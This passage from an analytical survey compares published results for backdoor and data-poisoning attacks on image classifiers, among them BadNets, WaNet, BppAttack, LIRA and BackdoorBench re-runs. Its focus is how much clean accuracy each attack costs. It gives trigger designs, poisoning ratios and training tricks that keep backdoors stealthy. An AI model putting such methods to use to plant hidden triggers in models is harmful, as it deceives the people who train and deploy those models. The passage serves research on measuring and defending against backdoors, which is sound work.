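| Hello Kitty, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Random noise, 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Only one of the sixteen drops exceeds one point. The test set had ten images per person, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.36 points for a difference, so most of the smaller drops could be due to chance. But the fainter blend reduced accuracy more for both patterns and every number of images. This is probably because a face with 2% of a cartoon mixed in is almost identical to the original but labeled with the wrong name. The network can barely distinguish it from a clean picture of the same person, so the loss on poisoned images conflicts with the loss on clean ones.

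An attacker could avoid the largest drop in clean accuracy and still succeed almost as often. With the Hello Kitty pattern at a training ratio of 0.02 and 1,154 images, the attack success rate was 99.92% at a test ratio of 0.2. With a training ratio of 0.05 and 577 images, the success rate was still 99.61%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.22 points. Random noise at a training ratio of 0.2 with 115 images reached 97.43% success, but only when the test ratio was 0.5.

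Chen and colleagues also used pictures of glasses as triggers, either opaque or blended. With these triggers, clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, a drop of at most about 0.3 points. In their simplest attack, they mislabelled five noisy copies of one person's photograph. Across ten nearly identical repetitions, clean accuracy varied by 0.35 points, from 97.50% to 97.85%.

### Attacks that keep the labels correct

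A clean-label attack needs more than a patch stamped on images of the target class, because the network can learn to classify a picture labelled "dog" from the dog itself and ignore the patch. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Even when they stamped 25% of the target class's images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

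Their solution was to make the poisoned images harder to recognize, so that the trigger became the easier clue. They had two ways to do it. One used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that turns short lists of numbers into realistic images. The attacker finds the numbers that reproduce an image of the target class, moves them part of the way toward those of another class and generates the image in between. The other method changes the pixels directly to mislead a separately trained network:

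$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

The attacker looks for the image $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that maximizes that network's loss, then adds the trigger. The label $y$ still looks correct to a person. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier manuscript by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, combined the two ideas, so the attack appears in the literature under both names.

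Turner and colleagues poisoned between 20 and all 5,000 of the training images in a class, or 0.04% to 10% of the whole training set. Without data augmentation, the pixel method achieved over 50% success for half of the target classes with 75 poisoned images. Random cropping and flipping made a trigger in one corner almost useless, so they copied it into all four corners. They also made it fainter. This version worked with augmentation when at least 300 images were poisoned, especially if the attacker used the trigger at full strength at test time.

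Turner and colleagues reported clean accuracy of 92% with augmentation and 87% without it, and saw no apparent effect from the attacks. The difference between the two figures reflects augmentation, not the backdoor. They gave no separate benign accuracy, so a reader can't calculate the drop. Even a benign accuracy of "92%" would not rule out a drop of almost one point, because both figures would be rounded.

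In the one clear failure they reported, they poisoned every training image in the target class, and the network misclassified all clean test images of that class. On CIFAR-10, this lowers overall clean accuracy by about nine points. Barni, Kallas and Tondi had warned in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) that poisoning too much of a class would make the network depend on the trigger instead of learning the class's real features.

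Their own attack, usually called SIG, leaves the images recognizable and adds a weak signal across the whole picture. For traffic signs, the signal is a wave that varies from left to right:

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, $m$ is the number of columns, $f$ is the number of waves across the image and $\Delta$ is their strength. Barni and colleagues used six waves with a strength of 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For MNIST they used a ramp, $v(i,j) = j\Delta/m$, that gradually brightens the dark background toward one side.

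On MNIST, the benign network had an accuracy of 0.99, and the backdoored networks stayed above 0.97 even when 40% of the target digit's images, or about 4% of the training set, carried the ramp. The drop was therefore at most about two points. At that poisoning level, when the ramp was as weak in testing as in training, success rates for four target digits ranged from 69% to 91%. With half as much poisoning, the rates for two of the four digits fell below 30%.

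For the traffic-sign test, Barni and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, on the 16 most common classes of GTSRB. They poisoned 20% of the target class, or a little over 1% of the training images. Benign accuracy was about 0.98, and backdoored accuracy was above 0.95 in every class, so the average drop was below about three points and no class lost more than five. These figures rule out a drop as large as the one on American speed-limit signs, but they don't establish whether the average loss was under one point.

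Across four target signs, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest test signal and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. Each rate covers only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so the rate over the other classes would be lower.

### A different trigger for every image

The attacks above use the same pattern in every poisoned image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) designed SSBA to give each image its own pattern. They trained an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder hides a short text, such as the name of the target class, in an image as noise that depends on the image and is too faint to see, and the decoder recovers the text. The attacker runs some training images through the encoder and relabels them, and the victim trains a classifier on them as usual.

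SSBA has no original figures for small images. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on 224 × 224 images from the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M and a subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy dropped by 0.3 points on the ImageNet subset. Any SSBA result for CIFAR or GTSRB comes from a re-run. A 32 × 32 image has about one forty-ninth as many pixels in which to hide the attack's text.

The face experiment used 100 people, a ResNet-18 and a poisoning ratio of 10%. Clean accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.5%, a drop of 0.8 points, with a 100% attack success rate. In the same test, BadNets lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and the blended attack lowered it by 1.6.

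Other results in the paper show that this ranking is fragile. When Li and colleagues changed only the target person, SSBA's clean accuracy was 97.3%, 97.6% and 97.2%, or drops of 0.0, −0.3 and 0.1 points. When they used an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs instead of faces, the drop on the same dataset was 1.7 points. The headline figure of 0.8 points comes from one configuration. Li and colleagues did not repeat these runs with different seeds, so it's unclear how much of the variation is due to chance.

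### The published figures together

The drops below are differences between published accuracies. Where a paper reports only a limit, the table gives the largest drop it allows.

| Attack | Data and model | Poisoning ratio | Benign accuracy (%) | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 90 single-target attacks | MNIST, small network | Not stated | 99.5 | 99.33 to 99.55 | −0.05 to 0.17 | At least 99.91 |
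| BadNets, all-to-all | MNIST, small network | Not stated | 99.50 | 99.52 | −0.02 | 99.4 |
| BadNets, yellow square | US signs, Faster R-CNN | All stop signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 0.7 | 90.3 |
| BadNets, bomb | US signs, Faster R-CNN | Not stated | 90.0 | 87.1 | 2.9 | 94.2 |
| BadNets, flower | US signs, Faster R-CNN | Not stated | 90.0 | 90.2 | −0.2 | 93.7 |
| BadNets, yellow square, random targets | US signs, Faster R-CNN | Not stated | 90.0 | 86.4 | 3.6 | 98.7 (any wrong answer) |
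| Blended, Hello Kitty at 0.02, 1,154 images | YouTube faces, DeepID | About 0.19% | 97.83 | 95.59 | 2.24 | 99.92 |
| Blended, noise at 0.2, 115 images | YouTube faces, DeepID | About 0.02% | 97.83 | 97.82 | 0.01 | 97.43 |
| Label-consistent, part of the class poisoned | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.04% to 2.5% | **Missing** | 92 with augmentation, 87 without | Unknown | Over 50 for half the classes at 0.15%, without augmentation |
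| SIG, ramp | MNIST, small network | 2% to 4% | About 99 | Above 97 | Up to about 2 | 23 to 99 |
| SIG, wave | GTSRB (16 classes), LeNet-5 | About 1% | About 98 | Above 95 in every class | Up to about 3 | 26 to 93 on the seven easiest classes |
| SSBA | MS-Celeb-1M faces, ResNet-18 | 10% | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.8 | 100 |
| SSBA | CIFAR, GTSRB | No original test | **Missing** | **Missing** | Unknown | **Missing** |

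## Original figures for input-aware, WaNet and other attacks that control training

The papers that introduced the input-aware attack and WaNet, the two best-known attacks that control training, give no benign accuracy, so the attacks' clean-accuracy drops are unknown. Controlling training should make it easier to keep clean accuracy high, because the attacker can change the loss function, train for longer and adjust the trigger until the model does well on both clean and triggered images.

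### The input-aware attack

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, wanted a trigger that would work only on the image it was made for. Their trigger $t$ consists of a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of the image $x$:

$$\mathcal{B}(x,t) = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$$

In the input-aware attack, a second neural network, called the generator, takes each image and produces a trigger for it. The part of the generator that makes the pattern is trained together with the classifier, while the part that makes the mask is trained first and then frozen. SSBA also gives every image its own trigger, but its encoder is fully trained before the victim trains the classifier.

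Each time training reaches an image, the program picks one of three modes at random:

- In attack mode (probability 0.1), the image gets its own trigger and the target label.
- In cross-trigger mode (probability 0.1), the image gets a trigger made for a different image and keeps its correct label.
- In clean mode (probability 0.8), nothing changes.

The cross-trigger mode teaches the classifier to ignore a trigger on the wrong image. The generator could defeat this by making the same pattern for every image, so Nguyen and Tran added a diversity loss, which grows when two different images $x$ and $x'$ get similar patterns:

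$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}$$

When the input-aware attack was trained without its diversity loss, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. The generator made the same pattern for every image, and the classifier had to give the same triggered picture both its correct label and the target label. Any attacker would discard such a model, so published drops don't include failures like this. Removing the cross-trigger mode didn't affect clean accuracy, but a trigger made for one image then worked on others.

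The random choice of mode also protects clean accuracy. Training lasted about 600 epochs, and the classifier saw each image unaltered in roughly 480 of them, so no clean image was permanently lost from training.

Models backdoored with the input-aware attack had a clean accuracy of 99.54% on MNIST, 94.65% on CIFAR-10 and 99.27% on GTSRB. Nguyen and Tran wrote that this matched the performance of benign models, but gave no figures for those models. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model correctly classified only 88.16% of images carrying another image's trigger, a side effect that clean accuracy does not measure.

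### WaNet

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, replaced the added pattern with a slight distortion of the whole picture. The attacker creates one warping field, which tells every pixel where to take its colour from, and uses it for all triggered images:

1. Place a $k \times k$ grid of control points over the image and give each point a random horizontal and vertical shift.
2. Divide the shifts by their mean absolute value and multiply them by a strength $s$.
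3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Limit the shifts so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the image.
5. Build the warped image. Where a shifted position falls between pixels, blend the colours of its neighbours.

The first four steps give the field

$$M = \phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(\text{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)) \times s)\big)$$

where $\psi$ is the division by the mean, $\uparrow$ the interpolation and $\phi$ the limit at the border. Nguyen and Tran used $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, which makes the distortion almost invisible.

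Training again has three modes. With $\mathcal{W}$ as the warping operation and $c(y)$ as the attacker's label for class $y$, they are

$$(x,y) \mapsto \begin{cases} (x,\,y) & \text{clean, probability } 0.7 \\ (\mathcal{W}(x,M),\,c(y)) & \text{attack, probability } 0.1 \\ (\mathcal{W}(x,M+\text{noise}),\,y) & \text{noise, probability } 0.2 \end{cases}$$

In noise mode, an image gets a randomly altered warp and keeps its true label, so the network has to learn the attacker's particular warp. Networks trained without this mode reacted to small pixel artifacts instead. They had similar clean accuracy and attack success, but Neural Cleanse detected them. This defence searches for an unusually small patch that makes the network assign every image to one class.

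WaNet's noise mode complicates the choice of baseline because training on warped images with correct labels is a form of data augmentation. Comparing the backdoored model with a benign model trained without warping would show how much accuracy the user loses. To find how much of that loss comes from the backdoor, the comparison would also need a benign model trained with the noise mode but not the attack mode.

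The table gives clean accuracy in percent, with attack success in brackets, for both attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 99.54 (99.54) | 94.65 (99.32) | 99.27 (99.84) |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 99.46 (98.47) | 94.49 (93.16) | 98.93 (98.13) |
| WaNet, all-to-one | 99.52 (99.86) | 94.15 (99.55) | 98.97 (98.78) |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 99.44 (95.90) | 94.43 (93.36) | 99.39 (98.31) |

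Nguyen and Tran also tested WaNet on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they sorted into eight classes by whether the person wore make-up, smiled or had an open mouth. The all-to-one clean accuracy is 78.99% in the results table but 79.77% in the text. The GTSRB figure is also uncertain, because the code page for *WaNet* lists 98.87% instead of the paper's 98.97%, although VinAI Research says there that the released models should reproduce the paper's clean accuracies.

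The CIFAR-10 figure of 94.15% may be unusually low for WaNet. In a stability test, Nguyen and Tran trained eight WaNet models, each with a different warping field, and clean accuracy was 94.42 ± 0.08%. They didn't define the ± figure, but if it is a standard deviation, the model in the main results is more than three standard deviations below the mean.

### What follows without a benign accuracy

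According to Nguyen and Tran, WaNet's networks classified clean images "like any benign models". But the tables in the paper and its appendix don't include a benign model, and neither do the results on the code page.

The figures still limit how large the drop can be, because no benign model can exceed 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the all-to-one drop is at most 0.48 points for WaNet and 0.46 for the input-aware attack. On GTSRB, the limits are 1.03 and 0.73 points. The one-point claim therefore holds on MNIST and almost certainly on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, the limits are 5.85 and 5.35 points, which are too high to show whether the claim holds.

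Using another paper's baseline doesn't settle the matter either. WaNet's 94.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.50 points higher than that of Wu and colleagues' benign network but 1.22 points lower than that of Pang and colleagues'.

*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) provides a closer comparison, since it follows WaNet's choice of networks. Its benign PreAct-ResNet18 reached 94.88% on CIFAR-10. WaNet's drop was 0.73 points in the main result and averaged 0.46 in the stability test, while the input-aware attack's was 0.23. On GTSRB, the benign accuracy is 99.31% in one table and 99.52% in another, so WaNet's drop is either 0.34 or 0.55 points and the input-aware attack's is either 0.04 or 0.25. If the higher baseline is right, WaNet more than doubled the number of errors, even though its drop was well under the one-point limit.

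These estimates only weakly support the one-point claim, because the benign and backdoored models come from different groups and the training schedules may differ. The WaNet clean accuracies in *BppAttack* all match the original paper's to two decimal places, so they don't look like an independent repetition. In Wu and colleagues' later re-runs, both attacks had lower clean accuracy than in the original papers.

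### BppAttack

The trigger in *BppAttack* is a small reduction in the number of colours. An ordinary image has 8 bits per colour channel, or 256 brightness levels numbered from 0 to 255. By default, the attacker keeps only 5 bits, or 32 levels, and rounds each value $x$ to the nearest of them:

$$T(x) = \frac{255}{31}\,\text{round}\left(\frac{31x}{255}\right)$$

Rounding changes a value by at most about four steps out of 255. Dithering then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide bands of colour.

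Such a faint trigger is hard to learn with the ordinary loss, so Wang and colleagues used contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent images with the same label similarly and images with different labels differently. They also added images with other small perturbations that push the network towards the target class, and trained it not to treat those perturbations as triggers.

Unlike the two earlier papers, *BppAttack* includes benign accuracies. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 94.88% to 94.54% in the all-to-one attack and to 94.73% in the all-to-all attack. Wang and colleagues also ran the all-to-one attack on four other networks:

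| Network | Benign accuracy (%) | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.54 | 0.34 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.21 | 93.79 | 0.42 |
| SENet18 | 94.79 | 94.49 | 0.30 |
| ResNeXt29 | 94.83 | 94.68 | 0.15 |
| DenseNet121 | 95.35 | 95.20 | 0.15 |

Each of these drops is small enough to be due to chance, but all five networks lost accuracy, which would happen only once in 32 times if the attack had no effect. The average drop is 0.27 points, with a standard error of about 0.1 if accuracy varies between seeds by 0.15 points, as in Jordan's experiments. The attack as a whole therefore probably lowers clean accuracy, by well under one point. It is less clear that the backdoor causes the drop, because Wang and colleagues didn't say how they trained the benign models, and contrastive learning could change clean accuracy without any trigger.

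On GTSRB, accuracy dropped by 0.06 points, or about eight test images, in both the all-to-one attack (99.31% to 99.25%) and the all-to-all attack (99.52% to 99.46%). The two benign accuracies differ by 0.21 points, more than three times the measured drop, so the data show only that any loss was small.

Wang and colleagues also varied how often training used triggered images. Between 2.5% and 30%, they saw no effect on clean accuracy.

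### LIRA

In Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, the attacker learns an almost invisible trigger by training a generator $g$ against the classifier. The generator adds noise to the image:

$$T(x) = x + g(x), \qquad \|g(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.005, so on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 no value changes by much more than one brightness level out of 256. The classifier's loss weights clean and triggered images equally, so triggered images have a much larger role than in WaNet.

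Doan and colleagues needed two training stages to keep clean accuracy high. For the first 50 epochs, they updated the generator and the classifier in turn. This was enough on MNIST, but on the other datasets the classifier did not reach the clean accuracy of a benign one. They suggested that these datasets need longer training, since even a benign classifier takes two or three epochs to reach its best accuracy on MNIST but several hundred on the others. For the remaining 950 epochs, they froze the generator and trained only the classifier. A benign classifier used as a matched baseline would therefore also need 1,000 epochs of training.

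They reported clean accuracies of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on GTSRB, with complete attack success in the all-to-one setting. They described the clean accuracies as similar to those of classifiers trained only on clean data, but didn't list any for comparison. *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, by Doan, Lao and colleagues, lists a "clean accuracy" of 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.99 for GTSRB among the training settings, but doesn't name the model. If these are benign accuracies, the drops are below one point, but they can't be calculated more precisely because the figures are rounded to whole percentages.

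### The blind attack

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) studied an attacker who can change only the code that computes the loss. The victim runs this code on their own clean data, and the attacker never sees the data or the finished model. During training, the code creates triggered copies of the images and adds a second loss for them.

The attacker has to balance the two tasks without being able to measure the result. If the backdoor gets too much weight, clean accuracy suffers, and if it gets too little, the network doesn't learn the trigger. The code therefore calculates the weights $\alpha_i$ during training from the gradients $\nabla\ell_i$, which show how each loss $\ell_i$ changes with the network's weights:

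$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k} \left\| \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \nabla \ell_i \right\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i = 1, \; \alpha_i \ge 0$$

The solution gives an update that reduces all the losses at once, if there is one.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on small images using MultiMNIST, not CIFAR or GTSRB. Each 28 × 28 MultiMNIST image shows two handwritten digits side by side, which the network classifies as one number. One trigger made the network output the sum of the digits and another made it output their product, so it classified an image of 73 as 10 or 21, depending on the trigger.

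The benign network reached 95.76% accuracy. With calculated weights, the backdoored network reached 96.04%, a gain of 0.28 points. With each loss fixed at a weight of one third, it reached 94.48%, a drop of 1.28 points, and the backdoors were also less effective. The text puts the advantage of calculated weights at 3% or more, but the accuracies in the table differ by 1.56 points.

This comparison shows more about how a backdoor affects clean accuracy than the high accuracies of WaNet or LIRA do. With the same task and triggers, whether the attack met the one-point limit depended on how the losses were weighted. The small gain is weaker evidence because it would be within sampling error if the test set had 10,000 images, as MNIST's does.

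### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

The largest drops come from an attack that edits a model after training. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) changed some of the weights in the fully connected layers of a benign classifier. The changes pass a signal from the trigger through the layers to the target class, and random noise added to the same weights hides the signal. They proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can distinguish the edited model from a clean one with similar noise.

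The baseline for this design is almost ideal because it is the same network before the edit. It needs no second training run, so differences in seed, schedule or augmentation can't explain the drop in clean accuracy. The tests covered three architectures on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, or 1.5 to 8 according to the abstract. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer.

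Even the smallest loss in that range breaks the one-point rule. The attacker gives up accuracy in return for a backdoor that is provably hard to detect. Choudhary and colleagues also proved that the noise alone changes none of the original classifier's answers if the classifier is confident enough in them. In that case, the loss must come from the backdoor signal. Gu and colleagues also saw accuracy fall by several points when they amplified neurons in a trained traffic-sign network, so editing a network directly may generally reduce accuracy more than training a backdoor into it.

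Other recent results show how stable clean accuracy is across versions of an attack, but include no benign accuracy from which to calculate a drop. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduces a clean-label attack with a trigger computed from a formula. With 20 poisoned images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 94.43% over all ten target classes, and attack success averaged 93.04%. On CIFAR-100, with 50 poisoned images and ten targets, the averages were 76.60% and 97.60%. So few poisoned images are unlikely to lower clean accuracy much, because 20 images are 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set and their labels are correct.

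*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes an attack that blends random pieces of a dog's face into CIFAR-10 images, with "dog" as the target class. As the blend ratio rose from 0.2 to 0.8, making the trigger more visible, attack success increased from 88.33% to 100%, while clean accuracy stayed between 91.20% and 91.51% with no clear trend. This comparison would not reveal a drop in clean accuracy shared by all the blend ratios.

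### Measured drops and accuracies without a baseline

The attacks in the table are all-to-one unless marked otherwise. "Partly matched" means that the benign model has the same architecture as the backdoored model, but the paper doesn't state the benign model's training schedule. Where a paper gives no benign accuracy, the drop column shows the largest drop possible given the backdoored accuracy.

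| Baseline | Attack | Data | Benign accuracy (%) | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Blind, calculated weights | MultiMNIST | 95.76 | 96.04 | −0.28 | 95.17 (add), 95.47 (multiply) |
| Matched | Blind, fixed weights | MultiMNIST | 95.76 | 94.48 | 1.28 | 93.13 (add), 94.03 (multiply) |
| Matched | Sparse Backdoor (Choudhary and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, SVHN | Same model before the edit | Varies | 1.5 to 8.5 | 93.5 to 99.6 on CIFAR-10 |
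| Partly matched | BppAttack, five networks | CIFAR-10 | 94.21 to 95.35 | 93.79 to 95.20 | 0.15 to 0.42 | 99.91 to 100 |
| Partly matched | BppAttack, all-to-all | CIFAR-10 | 94.88 | 94.73 | 0.15 | 94.32 |
| Partly matched | BppAttack | GTSRB | 99.31 | 99.25 | 0.06 | 99.96 |
| Partly matched | BppAttack, all-to-all | GTSRB | 99.52 | 99.46 | 0.06 | 99.29 |
| None | Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | **Missing** | 94.65 | At most 5.35 | 99.32 |
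| None | Input-aware | GTSRB | **Missing** | 99.27 | At most 0.73 | 99.84 |
| None | WaNet | CIFAR-10 | **Missing** | 94.15 | At most 5.85 | 99.55 |
| None | WaNet | GTSRB | **Missing** | 98.97 | At most 1.03 | 98.78 |
| None | LIRA | CIFAR-10 | **Missing** | 94 | At most 6.5 | 100 |
| None | LIRA | GTSRB | **Missing** | 99 | At most 1.5 | 100 |

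## BackdoorBench results on CIFAR, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet

In BackdoorBench, one research group ran all the attacks on the same networks and published benign accuracies for comparison. Readers can therefore calculate many of the CIFAR-10 drops that the original papers leave unknown. On the benchmark's most widely used network, the blended and low-frequency attacks reduce clean accuracy by less than one percentage point at every poisoning ratio. BadNets reduces it by more than one point when it poisons 5% or more of the images, and the two training-controlled attacks do so at every ratio.

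### The two versions of the benchmark

In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested eight attacks at five poisoning ratios on five networks and four datasets. They ran each attack once without a defence and once against each of nine defences, for up to 8,000 combinations. By 2024, Wu and colleagues had implemented 20 attacks, including BppAttack, LIRA and the blind attack, and evaluated 12 of them on four networks and the same four datasets. Only the runs without a defence are useful here, because a defence can change clean accuracy.

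The 2024 paper shows the accuracies of individual backdoored models in charts. Exact figures for CIFAR-10 come from the 2022 experiments, listed in full in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* by Wu, Chen and colleagues.

The eight attacks in the 2022 version are BadNets, blended, label-consistent, SIG, SSBA, input-aware, WaNet and low-frequency. The low-frequency attack poisons the training data. The attacker starts from a single noise pattern that misleads a trained network on many images, then filters out the fine detail to leave a smooth trigger that is harder to detect.

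All attacks are all-to-one, with class 0 ("airplane" in CIFAR-10) as the target. The BadNets trigger is a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner. The blended attack uses a Hello Kitty picture at a blend ratio of 0.2. SIG uses six waves with a strength of 40, twice what Barni and colleagues used in their traffic-sign training images.

Wu and colleagues used the original authors' recommended settings for each attack where these existed. Otherwise they looked for values that gave results close to the published ones, and kept those values in all other experiments. Because they did not tune each attack separately for each dataset and network, there was less room to adjust an attack until its clean-accuracy drop fell below one point.

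### Training schedules and seeds

Training lasted 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 50 on GTSRB and 200 on Tiny ImageNet. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell smoothly towards zero in the data-poisoning runs on CIFAR and GTSRB.

The input-aware attack and WaNet used a different learning-rate schedule, with cuts at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. If these runs also lasted 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, as the shared settings suggest, training ended before the first cut took effect. In that case, the benign network is not a matched baseline for either attack, and part of their drop in clean accuracy probably comes from the schedule.

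It's also unclear what augmentation the networks were trained with. In 2022, Wu and colleagues wrote that they used only basic training, without extras such as augmentation. But their benign network reached 93.90% on CIFAR-10, whereas Jordan's networks averaged 87.5% without cropping and flipping. The 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues also suggests that augmentation slowed the learning of the small BadNets patch. So the networks were probably trained with some augmentation. The comparison is fair if the benign and backdoored networks had the same kind, which is likely in a shared codebase.

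Each published accuracy comes from a single run with seed 0. Wu and colleagues repeated some CIFAR-10 experiments with five seeds but plotted attack success rates, not clean accuracies, so the repeats don't show how much the clean-accuracy drops vary from seed to seed.

### Benign accuracies

The two versions have different baselines, even for the same network and dataset. The table gives benign accuracy in percent.

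| Version | Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.90 | 70.51 | 98.46 | 57.28 |
| 2022 | VGG-19 without batch normalization | 91.38 | 60.21 | 95.84 | 46.13 |
| 2022 | EfficientNet-B3 | 64.69 | 48.92 | 87.39 | 41.08 |
| 2022 | MobileNetV3-Large | 84.44 | 50.73 | 93.99 | 38.78 |
| 2022 | DenseNet-161 | 86.82 | 57.57 | 92.49 | 51.73 |
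| 2024 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.65 | 70.97 | 98.11 | 57.81 |
| 2024 | VGG-19 with batch normalization | 92.09 | 66.48 | 98.01 | 44.94 |
| 2024 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.4 | 73.46 | 97.60 | 66.11 |
| 2024 | ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 96.56 | 84.59 | 98.84 | 76.98 |

For PreAct-ResNet18, the 2022 and newer baselines differ by 0.25 to 0.53 points. This difference can change whether a drop exceeds the one-point limit, so the 2022 attacks are best compared with the 2022 baseline. The newer baseline was in use by January 2024, when Wu and colleagues published the same benign accuracies with a smaller library of 16 attacks.

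VGG-19 results need more care because the 2022 and 2024 versions used different networks under nearly the same name. The 2024 network has batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals between layers and usually makes training more stable. On GTSRB, one BadNets model built on the 2022 network reached 96.14% clean accuracy. That is 0.30 points above its own baseline, but comparing it with the 2024 baseline would suggest a drop of 1.87 points.

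### Testing the CIFAR-10 baseline

At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, or 50 images, the BadNets model classified only 1.23% of triggered images as the target class, so it had essentially not learned the backdoor. Its clean accuracy was 93.61%, close to the 2024 baseline of 93.65%. But the SSBA model also failed to learn its backdoor, with a success rate of 1.62%, and its clean accuracy was 93.89%, almost exactly the 2022 baseline. A single failed attack therefore isn't enough to tell which baseline is better.

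The six data-poisoning runs at 0.1% give a steadier reference when averaged. Their mean clean accuracy is 93.73%, between the two baselines, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. Jordan found a similar spread, 0.15 points, among benign networks that differed only in their seed. The six models are not strictly benign, since the Blended attack had a success rate of 56%, but their accuracies look like ordinary variation between runs. The 2022 baseline may be about 0.2 points too high, which would slightly inflate every drop reported below.

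### Drops on CIFAR-10

The table shows PreAct-ResNet18 at the two highest poisoning ratios. The drops are measured from the 2022 benign accuracy of 93.90%.

| Attack | Clean accuracy at 10% poisoning (%) | Drop (points) | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy at 5% poisoning (%) | Drop (points) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 | 2.58 | 95.03 | 92.64 | 1.26 | 88.74 |
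| Blended | 93.47 | 0.43 | 99.92 | 93.67 | 0.23 | 99.61 |
| Label-consistent | 84.59 | 9.31 | 99.92 | 93.29 | 0.61 | 99.50 |
| SIG | 84.48 | 9.42 | 98.27 | 93.64 | 0.26 | 97.09 |
| Low-frequency | 93.19 | 0.71 | 99.28 | 93.35 | 0.55 | 98.03 |
| SSBA | 92.88 | 1.02 | 97.86 | 93.27 | 0.63 | 94.91 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 | 3.23 | 98.26 | 91.52 | 2.38 | 90.20 |
| WaNet | 91.25 | 2.65 | 89.73 | 91.76 | 2.14 | 85.50 |

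Only two of the eight drops in clean accuracy are under one point at 10% poisoning, compared with five at 5%. With the 2024 baseline, the count at 10% rises to three, because SSBA's drop becomes 0.77 points. The count at 5% stays at five, as BadNets' drop becomes 1.01 points, still just over one. Each drop has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points, so SSBA's drop at 10% and BadNets' drop at 5% are too close to one point to say whether they are under it.

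The two drops of more than nine points are far outside that margin. Both come from clean-label attacks, which at a 10% poisoning ratio put the trigger on every airplane in the training set, as in the failure that Turner and colleagues reported. At 5%, half of the airplanes stay clean, and both attacks lower clean accuracy by well under one point while still succeeding more than 97% of the time. An attacker would therefore have little reason to choose the higher ratio.

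The next table gives the drops at lower poisoning ratios, with attack success in brackets.

| Attack | 1% poisoning | 0.5% poisoning | 0.1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.76 (74.73%) | 0.14 (50.06%) | 0.29 (1.23%) |
| Blended | 0.14 (94.88%) | 0.22 (93.30%) | 0.10 (56.11%) |
| Label-consistent | 0.12 (90.63%) | 0.24 (18.61%) | 0.08 (4.67%) |
| SIG | 0.08 (83.40%) | 0.10 (82.43%) | 0.17 (41.27%) |
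| Low-frequency | 0.34 (86.46%) | 0.05 (75.09%) | 0.35 (12.72%) |
| SSBA | 0.47 (73.44%) | 0.49 (35.67%) | 0.01 (1.62%) |
| Input-aware | 2.16 (79.18%) | 3.24 (56.06%) | 1.96 (47.32%) |
| WaNet | 3.25 (12.63%) | 2.63 (1.12%) | 1.72 (0.78%) |

Across all five ratios, 25 of the 40 drops are under one point, or 26 with the 2024 baseline. All 25 come from the 30 runs with data-poisoning attacks; the other ten runs used training-controlled attacks.

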